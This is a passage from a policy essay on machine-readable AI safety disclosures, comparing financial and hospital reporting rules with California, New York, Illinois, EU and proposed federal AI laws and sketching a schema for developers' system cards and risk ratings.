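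Leaving the reports as prose doesn't prevent this, though, because companies can also tick a box by writing a vague paragraph. *Quality over Quantity*, a 2025 Social Science Research Council essay on AI and company reporting, notes that 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports, but that SEC staff repeatedly had to ask companies for specifics. Structured data at least makes some checks easier. According to GAO, CMS reported in June 2026 that it was piloting automated checks to pick out suspicious hospital files for investigation. It has also decided to require identifying information that will make hospital files easier to match with insurers' files. If a hospital and an insurer publish different prices for the same contract, at least one of them needs to explain the difference. An AI regulator could compare a developer's results with an outside tester's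 in much the same way, if both used the same codes for the model and the test.

Critics could also argue that AI testing is too young for fixed fields, and that a schema written now would keep developers reporting tests that are no longer very informative. Accounting is centuries older, yet its taxonomy still doesn't cover everything. Under the rule described in the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a staff analysis of custom tags, companies may create one only if no standard tag fits. Custom tags made up about 18% of the total in 2017, and XBRL US (2025) gives 17% for 2024. Some of these tags are unnecessary. The law firm Cooley's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks* includes creating a tag when a standard one exists. But companies clearly need some way to report things the standard tags don't cover.

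Custom tags make filings harder to compare, since software can't match a concept that only one company uses. If a sixth of the items in a mature field don't fit the standard tags, the share in AI safety would presumably be higher. That is a good reason to standardise the things that change slowly, such as model version, test edition, number of tries and safeguard settings, and to let developers add new tests. It doesn't justify putting off a schema altogether. CMS left the layout to hospitals for three and a half years, and data companies had to do the standardising.

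### Writing for software

Another objection is that companies will start writing for the software that reads their reports, and there is good evidence that they do. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied how American companies changed their reports as more programs downloaded them. These automated downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

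The main test used Loughran and McDonald's 2011 publication of a list of words that signal bad news in financial writing. Investors' software could count those words to score a report's tone. Cao and colleagues compared companies whose reports attracted many automated downloads with companies whose reports attracted few, before and after the list appeared. The companies with many machine readers cut back on the listed words, relative to words that only general dictionaries class as negative. Audio-analysis software also rated their executives as sounding more positive and excited.

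In the published version, Cao and colleagues added a second event, the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that can also judge tone. They found a stronger effect among companies that needed outside finance, which have more to gain from a positive score, and among those less exposed to lawsuits. Companies with many machine readers may differ from others in ways that also affect their writing, but comparing the two sets of words makes that explanation less likely. A change of tone isn't necessarily deceptive, although the researchers mention manipulation as a possible outcome in their own summary of the study.

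This is a weaker argument against structured filing than it looks, because the companies were adjusting their prose, and language models already read prose system cards. A developer has less room to adjust the tone of a field that can only be "on", "off" or "partial". It can still pick a flattering number. For example, a field called "score" would accept either of OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra on the biology test, with or without refusals counted as correct. To prevent this, the schema has to specify how refusals count.

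### Spotting what changed

Software can also find changes that companies don't want to advertise. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared the text of American companies' annual and quarterly reports with their earlier reports, over two decades from 1995. Most companies reuse last year's wording, so a company that rewrites a passage may have a reason. The researchers built imaginary portfolios that bought shares in companies whose reports had barely changed and bet against those whose reports had changed a lot. The best of these would have earned 1.88% a month more than standard risk models predict, or over 22% a year.

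Changes to the reports also predicted lower earnings and even bankruptcies. Changes to the risk section and to passages about lawsuits or top executives were especially informative, according to Cohen and colleagues. Share prices didn't react when the reports came out but moved later, when the underlying problem appeared in the news or the accounts, which suggests that investors had missed the changes. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* notes that annual reports became more than six times longer between 1995 and 2014.

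For this, the researchers needed every past report, with a reliable date and in text that software could compare, but they didn't need tags. EDGAR keeps such an archive. The versions of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 share a cover date, so even finding the right pair to compare takes some work. Requiring a dated archive of every version would take little effort, and the archive could be useful before anyone agrees on a schema.

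The method would suit some AI documents better than others. Like an annual report, a safety framework is a text that one company revises over time, so a dropped commitment would stand out. A new system card describes a new model, so much of the text ought to change, and comparing it with the previous card would produce many harmless differences.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

CMS estimated in 2023 that its rule covered 7,098 hospitals. There are only a few frontier developers, and a regulator with a modest staff could read every card they publish, so structure would save less reading than it does in finance. Mistakes would also be harder to catch with so few reports to compare. A knee replacement priced at $1 million stands out among thousands of others. If one of five developers reports a score twice as high as the rest, the cause may be a typing error, a different method or a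 much better model.

AI testing also has few agreed measures. Accountants disagree about what counts as revenue in marginal cases, but they work from common rules, so XBRL only had to label the results. AI developers choose their own tests and scoring methods, which makes their results more like hospitals' incompatible prices than companies' audited accounts. A template could require each developer to state how many tries it allowed per task, so that readers would know which scores they couldn't compare, but it couldn't make developers run the same test.

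AI products also change faster than most companies do. A company that files in 2026 is normally the same business that filed in 2025, so its figures can be compared from year to year. In that time, an AI developer may release several models and alter the safeguards on each. A yearly or quarterly filing would often describe a product that has since changed, so the rules for AI filings would need to require a code for each version and an update when something important changes.

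US securities law requires companies to report significant events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Since 2023 the form has had an item for serious cybersecurity incidents. The Social Science Research Council essay proposes a similar item for AI incidents that materially affect a company, such as a model that misprices loans or an outage that interrupts a service. It also proposes a standing section on AI in the annual report, covering how the company tests and monitors its systems, who is responsible for them and which outside suppliers they depend on. Inline XBRL tags would let readers compare these disclosures.

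To show the need, the paper draws on 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all of them concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals and financial results. Safety rarely came up, although the text had not yet been fully analyzed. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together accounted for less than 1% of the filings.

The proposal would put AI disclosures into a system that already has forms, deadlines, software and a regulator used to handling tagged data. But it would cover only companies that file with the SEC, and would require them to report an incident only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. For example, a developer could discover that its model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, fix the safeguards before release and expect no effect on its profits. Safety researchers would want to know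 about the problem, but the company might not have to file anything.

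## What AI laws and bills say about format

Frontier developers must publish safety information and send some of it to a government office, even if they file nothing with the SEC. California's law has applied since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a bill in Congress would create a national database. The state laws list what developers must disclose but let them choose the format almost entirely, while the EU also provides forms and templates. Only the bill in Congress would clearly require frontier developers to publish their information in a machine-readable format.

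### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under this approach, developers choose and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims.

The California law covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must publish a safety framework on their websites and review it at least once a year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency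 report, and a large one must include the results of its safety assessments before it releases a new or substantially modified model.

The law sets very few rules for how developers present this information. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill notes that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, roughly those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

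Two kinds of information go to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify in writing.

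Both go through an online portal, which the public can also use to report incidents. As of August 2026, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page has a link and QR code for confidential submissions but no template or list of accepted file types. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page has a separate form for public comments on whom the law should cover. The department asks commenters to leave out confidential information and to send safety filings through the portal.

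### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can publish one set for both states.

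Every frontier developer's transparency report has to give seven facts:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the types of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework.

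The seven facts would fit easily into named fields, but the list leaves out a code for the exact model version, which a database would need most. The law is looser about the summaries, which matter more for safety. A developer could apparently summarise the results of a hacking test without giving the score, the number of tries or the state of the safeguards.

The RAISE Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A report that gave GPT-6 Astra's 63% on the biology test but left out the 90% might break that rule, although the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

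A developer can also meet the publication duty by putting the required information in a larger document, and the Act names system cards and model cards as examples. This saves the developer from writing the same thing twice, but it doesn't have to say where the eleven items are, even in a 200-page card. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to publish a required document and up to $3 million for later violations, but there is no penalty for publishing the document in a form that software can't read.

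California and New York have the same rule on redactions. Developers may remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. In a structured report, a field could contain "withheld" and the legal ground, so readers would know which fact was missing. But large developers only have to provide summaries, so they can leave out a test result without redacting anything, and then they apparently don't have to explain the omission.

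New York's filings go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body within the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

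Large developers also send DIGIT quarterly summaries of internal-use risks. Under the department's current guidance, these are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer can ask for a different schedule, but DIGIT must agree, whereas California only requires notice.

New York's closest equivalent to a schema for safety information is its incident report. DIGIT's reporting system must collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. California's law lists the same four items. Neither list includes an identifier for the model, so if a developer and a member of the public report the same event, staff may have to match the reports by reading the descriptions. From 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report with anonymised totals, which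 will be easier to compile if the system collects each item in a separate field.

The Act explicitly lets DIGIT set the form of only one filing, the disclosure statement from large developers. Developers must submit it every two years, or sooner if the facts change materially or ownership of the model is transferred. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and contains no test results. However, DIGIT can also make any rules it needs to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as making developers submit their safety frameworks, which they currently only have to publish. DIGIT could probably use these powers to require a template without new legislation.

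So far the office has concentrated on getting started. The deputy director for the Act, appointed in September, was its first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November. The National Law Review guide, written after the portal opened, covers the department's guidance on registration and deadlines but mentions no rules on format.

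A new state centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review the safety frameworks that developers publish, Infobae reports. Reviewers who have to compare several companies' frameworks would be among the first to benefit from a common layout.

### Illinois' SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, it requires safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, like the other two state laws, and adds annual independent audits. The act closely follows California's SB 53, so it probably leaves developers a similar choice of form.

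Mondaq reports that on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a single Frontier Governance Framework meant to align with all three states' requirements. If any of these states introduced a workable template, developers would have good reason to use it everywhere.

The lack of format rules may also help explain why these laws passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviews state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Companies were already publishing prose reports on their own websites, and the states largely made that compulsory.

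### The EU's forms, template and database

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission. The provider must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and must publish a summary of the content used to train it.

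The Act lists what the documentation must contain, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns much of that list into a Model Documentation Form. The form has fields for a unique model name, release dates, size, types of input and output, licences, training data, computing power and energy use. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

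The form also marks who should receive each item. For example, the authorities can ask for the exact number of parameters, while companies building on the model get only a range. Signatories agree to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The form is much closer to structured data than anything in the state laws, but it is a word-processor document with tick boxes and text fields. Two companies can fill the same field with descriptions that software can't compare. The AI Office receives the items marked for it only when it asks.

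The form also leaves out the results of dangerous-capability tests. For the most capable models, these go in a Safety and Security Model Report, which a different chapter of the code covers. Signatories send the report to the AI Office around the time of release and update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. They publish a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken their safeguards. The code describes what the report should cover but provides no form for it, so the reporting of results such as hacking-test scores is less standardised than the reporting of energy use.

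In July 2025, the Commission published a compulsory template for the public summary of training content. Providers state the size of their training data in broad ranges and describe its main sources, including public datasets, licensed material, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, they list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. The template sets the same headings in the same order for every model but doesn't specify a data format.

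Article 71, on a database of high-risk AI systems, is the only EU rule in this group that explicitly calls for machine-readable information. It says the public information should be "easily navigable and machine-readable". High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Once the relevant duties apply, providers will register each system's name, purpose and status, and the countries where it is available. Entries on policing, migration and border control go in a section closed to the public.

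A model such as GPT-6 Astra doesn't belong in this database just because it is powerful, but a recruitment tool built on it might belong there. The entry would describe the tool and its purpose, and a regulator looking for the model's cybersecurity results would have to go to the AI Office.

### H.R. 8094 and the Federal Trade Commission

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), a U.S. House bill, would put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, in charge of AI disclosures. The FTC would have a year to write the detailed rules, which would take effect 90 days after being issued. The bill provides for three disclosure routes, each for different readers.

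| Where the information goes | What it contains | Format |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's website | Information about each model for the public | Human-readable and consumer-friendly |
| A central FTC website | Substantially similar information | Machine-readable |
| The FTC, without public display | Sensitive or personal data, and anything that would compromise the model's cybersecurity | None specified; the FTC would set the submission process |

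For the invented Heron 2, the developer might explain in a paragraph on its page that the model can carry out some network attacks and what it does to prevent misuse. The FTC would publish the test score as data on its site, next to other companies' scores. Details that could help an attacker would go only to the FTC.

The public versions need only be "substantially similar", so they could end up with different information if a company corrects one but not the other. The FTC could avoid this by accepting a single tagged document, such as an Inline XBRL report, provided it could still collect the data on its own site.

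The required information is broader than in the state laws. It covers training data, data governance, languages, intended uses, limitations and computing power. It also includes the model's version, release date, knowledge cutoff and past edits, which would help readers track changes. Developers would have to report results on public or industry-standard benchmarks and describe the model's precautions in riskier situations, including in 12 listed areas. These include biological weapons and cybersecurity, which overlap with the state laws, and elections, loans and hiring, which reflect the FTC's interest in consumers.

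A description of precautions doesn't show whether they were active during a test. H.R. 8094 doesn't mention safeguard settings, the number of tries or the version of the test. The FTC would have to add such fields in its rules, and without them its database could show scores side by side that aren't comparable. The bill also doesn't define "machine-readable", but the FTC could borrow the definition in title 44 of the US Code.

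The bill would require the FTC to let a developer comply with "some or all" of the Act by publishing the necessary information in a larger document, such as a system card. How broadly to apply this option may be the most important choice the bill leaves to the agency. The FTC could limit it to the consumer-friendly version, so that companies could keep their system cards and also supply a data file. The wording would also let the FTC apply the option to everything, in which case a long PDF might be enough and the central database would lose much of its value.

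The bill's redaction rule is narrower than the states' rules. Companies could remove information to protect their own or the model's security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. Trade secrets aren't on the list, although a company might argue that they are "sensitive" information that it can submit confidentially. Companies would have to give each redaction a brief label and justification, even in documents sent only to the FTC. The bill sets no period for keeping the unredacted original.

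More companies would have to comply than under the state laws. A model would be covered if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, had more than 10 million monthly users, had more than 10 million monthly downloads, or performed at a high level on tasks that pose significant risks. Fully open-source models would be exempt. A company whose model builds on another covered model could link to the original developer's disclosures and report only its own significant changes.

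The FTC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to publish a machine-readable template to help small and new businesses. Larger developers could presumably use it too. The FTC would also review the requirements every year, which partly addresses the worry that a template would lock in outdated tests.

Representatives Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs introduced the bill on 26 March 2026, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. It has not become law. In late November, a summary of Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reported that several bipartisan proposals for mandatory federal rules had not become law either, and that the administration largely favoured voluntary safeguards. The summary did not name H.R. 8094.

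The frontier-model provisions in the draft Great American AI Act closely follow the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress passed such a law, it might replace the states' rules without adding a common data format.

### Should developers choose the form?

John Bailey compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). He argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The same reasoning counts against a template with a box for every important test, because the template would soon be out of date.

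*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes a dilemma for lawmakers. Acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better decisions later, and it relies on developers to design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise. Two of the report's writers have since joined organisations with a direct stake in how lawmakers resolve this dilemma. Michael Chen moved to California's Office of Emergency Services and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic.

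There is also a practical argument for leaving the laws as they are. New York's incident deadline already differs from California's, and if each state designed its own template, developers would have to enter the same facts several times. Their staff would spend time reconciling forms that they could have spent checking safety tests.

Evidence is much more useful if officials can compare it. New York and California both justified their laws by saying that developers' voluntary disclosures weren't consistent or sufficient. New York's legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", and California's portal page describes reporting in nearly the same words. Both laws require disclosure but do little to standardize it.

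*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 providers' frameworks against common criteria, which meant imposing a structure that the documents didn't share. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. In a template, those gaps would appear as blank fields. The study also found that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify. A template wouldn't fix that, because companies could still write "where appropriate" in its fields.

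The argument for flexibility is strongest for the reasoning in a safety framework, because companies use different methods and nobody knows which is best. It is much weaker for basic facts such as the model version, the date of a test or the state of the safeguards.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early choices, including how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports, to shape its approach for years. Their report's summary doesn't propose a template, but incident reports would be easier to sort if the portal collected the main facts in fields. New York seems better placed to start, because DIGIT has broad rulemaking powers and is still building its system. It would make sense for New York to agree the fields with California and Illinois first, while the three states ask for much the same information.

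| Measure | What developers publish | What they file | Redactions | Prescribed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, reviewed yearly; transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Incidents within 15 days and internal-use risk summaries every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Trade secrets, security, public safety and legal duties; explain the redaction and keep the original for five years | None for reports; four items for incidents |
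| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Incidents within 72 hours, quarterly internal-use risk summaries and a disclosure statement every two years, to DIGIT | Same as California | DIGIT sets the form of the disclosure statement; four items for incidents |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Safety framework and transparency reports | Incident reports | Probably similar to California | Probably none, since it follows California |
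| EU rules for general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation on request; under the code, safety reports to the AI Office around release | Code allows removal of sensitive details from published safety summaries | Template for training content; voluntary form for documentation; no form for safety reports |
| EU database of high-risk systems | Registration details, through the database | The same details, before the system goes on the market | Closed section for policing, migration and border control | Listed fields; public information should be machine-readable |
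| H.R. 8094, not in force | Consumer-friendly information on the developer's site and similar data on the FTC's | Specified information to the FTC, some of it confidential | Security, public safety and federal law; label and justify each one | Machine-readable for the FTC site, unless the FTC accepts a system card instead |

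## Designing a structured safety report

If New York's DIGIT or the FTC decided to write a template for safety reports, its staff could borrow from several existing designs for documenting AI systems, but none was designed for a document like the GPT-6 Astra card. Before choosing a file format, the staff would have to settle basic questions, starting with what a single record should describe.

### One model, several versions and products

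One record per model doesn't work, as Claude Opus 5.5 shows. Software developers use the model under the name claude-opus-5-5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks sent to it to an older model, Opus 4.8. It has also added a safeguard that makes the model harder to copy by stopping users from editing the model's earlier context, but only for API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Two customers who use the same name can therefore get different protections, and one who asks about hacking may get an answer from a different model.

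Testing adds more versions of a model, so a score reported for Claude Opus 5 may belong to a version that no customer can use. In the model's system card, Anthropic says that its tests used the final snapshot (a saved copy of the model) with safeguards on unless it specifies otherwise, which it does quite often. It ran the biology tests on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score for each test. For AI research skills, it used an earlier snapshot that it considers representative.

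Three linked types of record would keep these facts apart.

| Record | What it describes | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One fixed set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Capability tests, training facts |
| Deployed system | A model version with its safeguards, tools and access rules | Safeguard tests, who can use the product |
| Developer | All the company's models, including those it uses only internally | Risk ratings that cover several models |

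The system record would also cover the software around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the software company Red Hat, gives the example of an assistant that looks up a company's documents. The assistant's risk often depends more on who can access the document store than on the model.

Each record needs a permanent code for the model or system it describes. A product name is a poor code because the company can change the safeguards behind it without changing the name. The schema could list claude-opus-5-5 as an alias and give separate codes to the weights and to each system built on them. Codes also help when a developer doesn't want to name a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2". If Model 2 later goes on sale under another name, a permanent code would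 let readers connect the two names.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues also propose codes for safety hazards, such as ASH-2025-0142, modelled on the CVE numbers that security researchers use for software flaws. They would like a central body to issue the codes. Until one exists, they would let each company number its own hazards, though they admit that the codes could overlap. Putting the company's name in the code would prevent two companies from using the same code, but they could still give different codes to the same jailbreak.

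### Required fields, optional fields and prose

It makes sense to require a field if every developer can fill it in for every release and readers would misunderstand the report without it. Version codes, dates and safeguard settings meet both conditions. A score on a particular hacking benchmark doesn't, because benchmarks become less useful as models improve. For example, Anthropic dropped CyberGym from the Opus 5 card because the best models were already close to full marks. This is another reason to let developers choose most of their tests.

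A structured safety report also needs fields for its conclusions. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) lists six things that a reader must be able to identify before checking a safety claim. These apply to the conclusion about Opus 5 and CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons.

| Part of the claim | Entry for Opus 5 and CB-2 |
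|---|---|
| Subject | Claude Opus 5 |
| Scope | What the model can do, measured partly without safeguards |
| Threat | A well-resourced team developing a novel weapon |
| Threshold | The model can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists |
| Evidence | Automated biology tests and a protein-design trial |
| Decision | Not crossed; apply the same ASL-3 protections as for Opus 4.8 |

A schema also needs rules for blank fields. For the biology section, Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions (in which specialists try to draw out dangerous help) and ran no trials with human participants, on the grounds that Opus 5 doesn't go beyond Mythos 5. If the field for trials were blank, readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had skipped them or hidden the results. Samadi separates "not relevant", "not reported" and "redacted" when scoring a document, and gives a redaction partial credit if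 the developer explains it. A schema should add "not done" and ask for the reason.

The reasoning should mostly stay in prose rather than be reduced to preset options, but it can have labels. Anthropic organises the misalignment section of its Risk Report around eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four numbered sub-claims support it, some with weaker wording such as "somewhat unlikely". If each claim kept its number from one report to the next, a program could find every claim whose wording had become more or less confident.

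### Linking a conclusion to its evidence

A list of sources under each conclusion isn't enough, because the sources can conflict. In Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be the stronger model, partly because of a trial in which each model planned a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign. Each had to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 made two attempts at different effort settings, producing 17 unranked designs in one and none in the other.

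A list alone would show several tests on which the two models were about equal and one trial on which they weren't, but not which had more influence on the conclusion. The report should therefore label each link to show whether the evidence supports the conclusion, counts against it or provides background, and give the model snapshot and number of runs. Here, those details would show that the trial consisted of three runs and didn't use the final version of Opus 5. Anthropic does call the experiments small and says it hasn't repeated them at scale.

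The "background" label would be useful immediately. Anthropic says that its conclusion about Opus 5 no longer relies on its automated AI research tasks and that it reports them only for comparison. The model beat the thresholds on all but two of these tasks, which could alarm a reader who didn't know this. The most important evidence was Anthropic staff's experience of using the model, which didn't seem close to replacing them.

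Links also let software trace a conclusion through several documents. The alignment rating for Opus 5 refers to the card for Fable 5 and to an earlier risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic revised that update, a program could flag every later rating that depended on it.

### Version history and file format

ConductAtlas (2026) compared two versions of the Claude Sonnet 5 card in July and counted 251 modified sentences, but found no apparent change in the safety findings. Anthropic had added a changelog and adjusted spacing, punctuation and page numbers. A program that compared fields would probably have ignored nearly all of these edits.

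The schema should require developers to give a reason for each changed value, such as a corrected error, a rerun test or a redefined scale. Anthropic's capability index, for example, has a scale that changes. The company recalculates every model's score when it updates the underlying data, so a model's score in one card doesn't exactly match its score in the next. Anyone storing Opus 5's score of 162.1 also needs to store the edition of the index.

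In Red Hat's proposal, each changelog entry gives the type of change, the hazards it addresses and the parts of the system it affects. The proposal's invented example jumps from version 1.0 to 1.2, and readers can't tell whether version 1.1 existed. Requiring the changelog to list every version number, with unreleased ones marked "not released", would fix this.

The file format is comparatively easy to choose. JSON with a published schema would do, and so would a readable web page with embedded tags, like the SEC's Inline XBRL. Developers should produce the readable report and the data from the same source. If software had filled in the alignment rating from one field in both the summary and the body of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic wouldn't have had to correct it in the summary.

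### Comparing Claude Opus 5 with Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July 2026 and the Opus 5.5 card on 22 September. A short record of each might look like this, where CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons.

| Field | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Result of automatic comparison |
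|---|---|---|---|
| published | 2026-07-24 | 2026-09-22 | 60 days apart |
| alignment_risk | very low | low | Up one step |
| cb1 | yes | yes | No change |
| cb2 | no | no | No change |

The cards don't support the conclusion that Opus 5.5 is more likely than Opus 5 to act against people's wishes, though a journalist could reasonably read this that way.

Anthropic had already raised the rating for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 before it released Opus 5.5, citing its August Risk Report. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that its overall assessment "remains" low. Meanwhile, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the newer model has the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, a large set of simulated scenarios. Opus 5 had the best scores in July.

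The two labels may not measure the same thing either. For Opus 5, Anthropic rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" substantially enabled by its models' misaligned actions. For Opus 5.5, it rated the risk of "catastrophic harm from misalignment". The second definition looks narrower, because an outcome can be significantly harmful without being catastrophic. That makes the higher rating harder to interpret, though Anthropic may have meant the same thing both times. In the section on Opus 5, Anthropic doesn't quantify "very low" and adds only that the risk is higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

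A fuller record would let software notice these problems.

| Field | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| rating | very low | low |
| harm_rated | Significantly harmful outcomes | Catastrophic harm |
| applies_to | Anthropic's models | Not stated in the summary |
| rating_set_in | Mythos Preview risk update | August 2026 Risk Report |
| changed_by_this_model | no | no |
| scale_version | none | none |

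The program could now report that the labels and definitions differ and that neither model caused the change. It should not calculate a trend. Anthropic could make the comparison valid by defining each step of the scale, giving the scale a version number and using the same definition of harm in every card.

The July record might also be out of date. Anthropic says its Risk Reports cover all its models at the time of publication. If the August report covered Opus 5, the current rating for both models may be "low", even though the Opus 5 card still lists "very low". With a "replaced by" field, readers would know to check.

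The two weapons fields have the opposite problem, because "no change" hides some differences. Opus 5 got the same protections as the older Opus 4.8, while Opus 5.5 got the expanded biological safeguards that Anthropic uses for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The "yes" for CB-1 is also too definite, because Anthropic says it's difficult to be sure whether a model has crossed that threshold and treats both models as if they had. The permitted values should include "treated as crossed". For CB-2, the August Risk Report lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. Readers need the policy version in both records to know whether the two "no" answers refer to the same threshold.

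The change to "low" still matters. Anthropic became less confident about the safety of its models, and a regulator should know that, so the developer's record should include the change with its date and reason. The audit scores also don't prove that Opus 5.5 is safer in every way. When Anthropic tested it as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. This shows a risk of misuse by people, which an alignment rating doesn't measure.

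### What existing designs can express

*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a complete report format. It is designed for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. Its human-readable layer is a one-page visual summary with nine sections, including intended use, risks, data processing and people's control over the system's decisions. Its machine-readable layer covers the same subjects as a network of linked facts in RDF, a web standard for describing how things relate. An ontology, a schema that also defines the relationships between terms, gives each link a fixed meaning.

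The researchers use the example of Proctify, an invented system that watches students through their webcams during exams and raises more false alarms for those who wear glasses. The data layer can link that risk to the students it affects, the harm it could cause and the measures against it. A regulator could then search for every system with a risk of discrimination and no measure to reduce it. Software can also check the record against rules, for instance to suggest whether a system counts as high-risk.

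The evidence that people would find AI Cards usable is thin. Golpayegani and colleagues surveyed 23 postgraduate students of law, data and AI, some of whom already had senior jobs. The students rated how usable they expected the cards to be, but did not have to find facts in a real filing. The format scored 66.3 out of 100 on an adapted version of a standard usability questionnaire, and respondents leaned slightly towards thinking that users would need technical help.

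A bigger obstacle for frontier developers is that AI Cards starts from a system's intended use, and most of the other sections depend on it. Unlike Proctify, which has one purpose, GPT-6 Astra has thousands. AI Cards also leaves the details of a model to a separate model card, but a frontier safety report is largely about the model.

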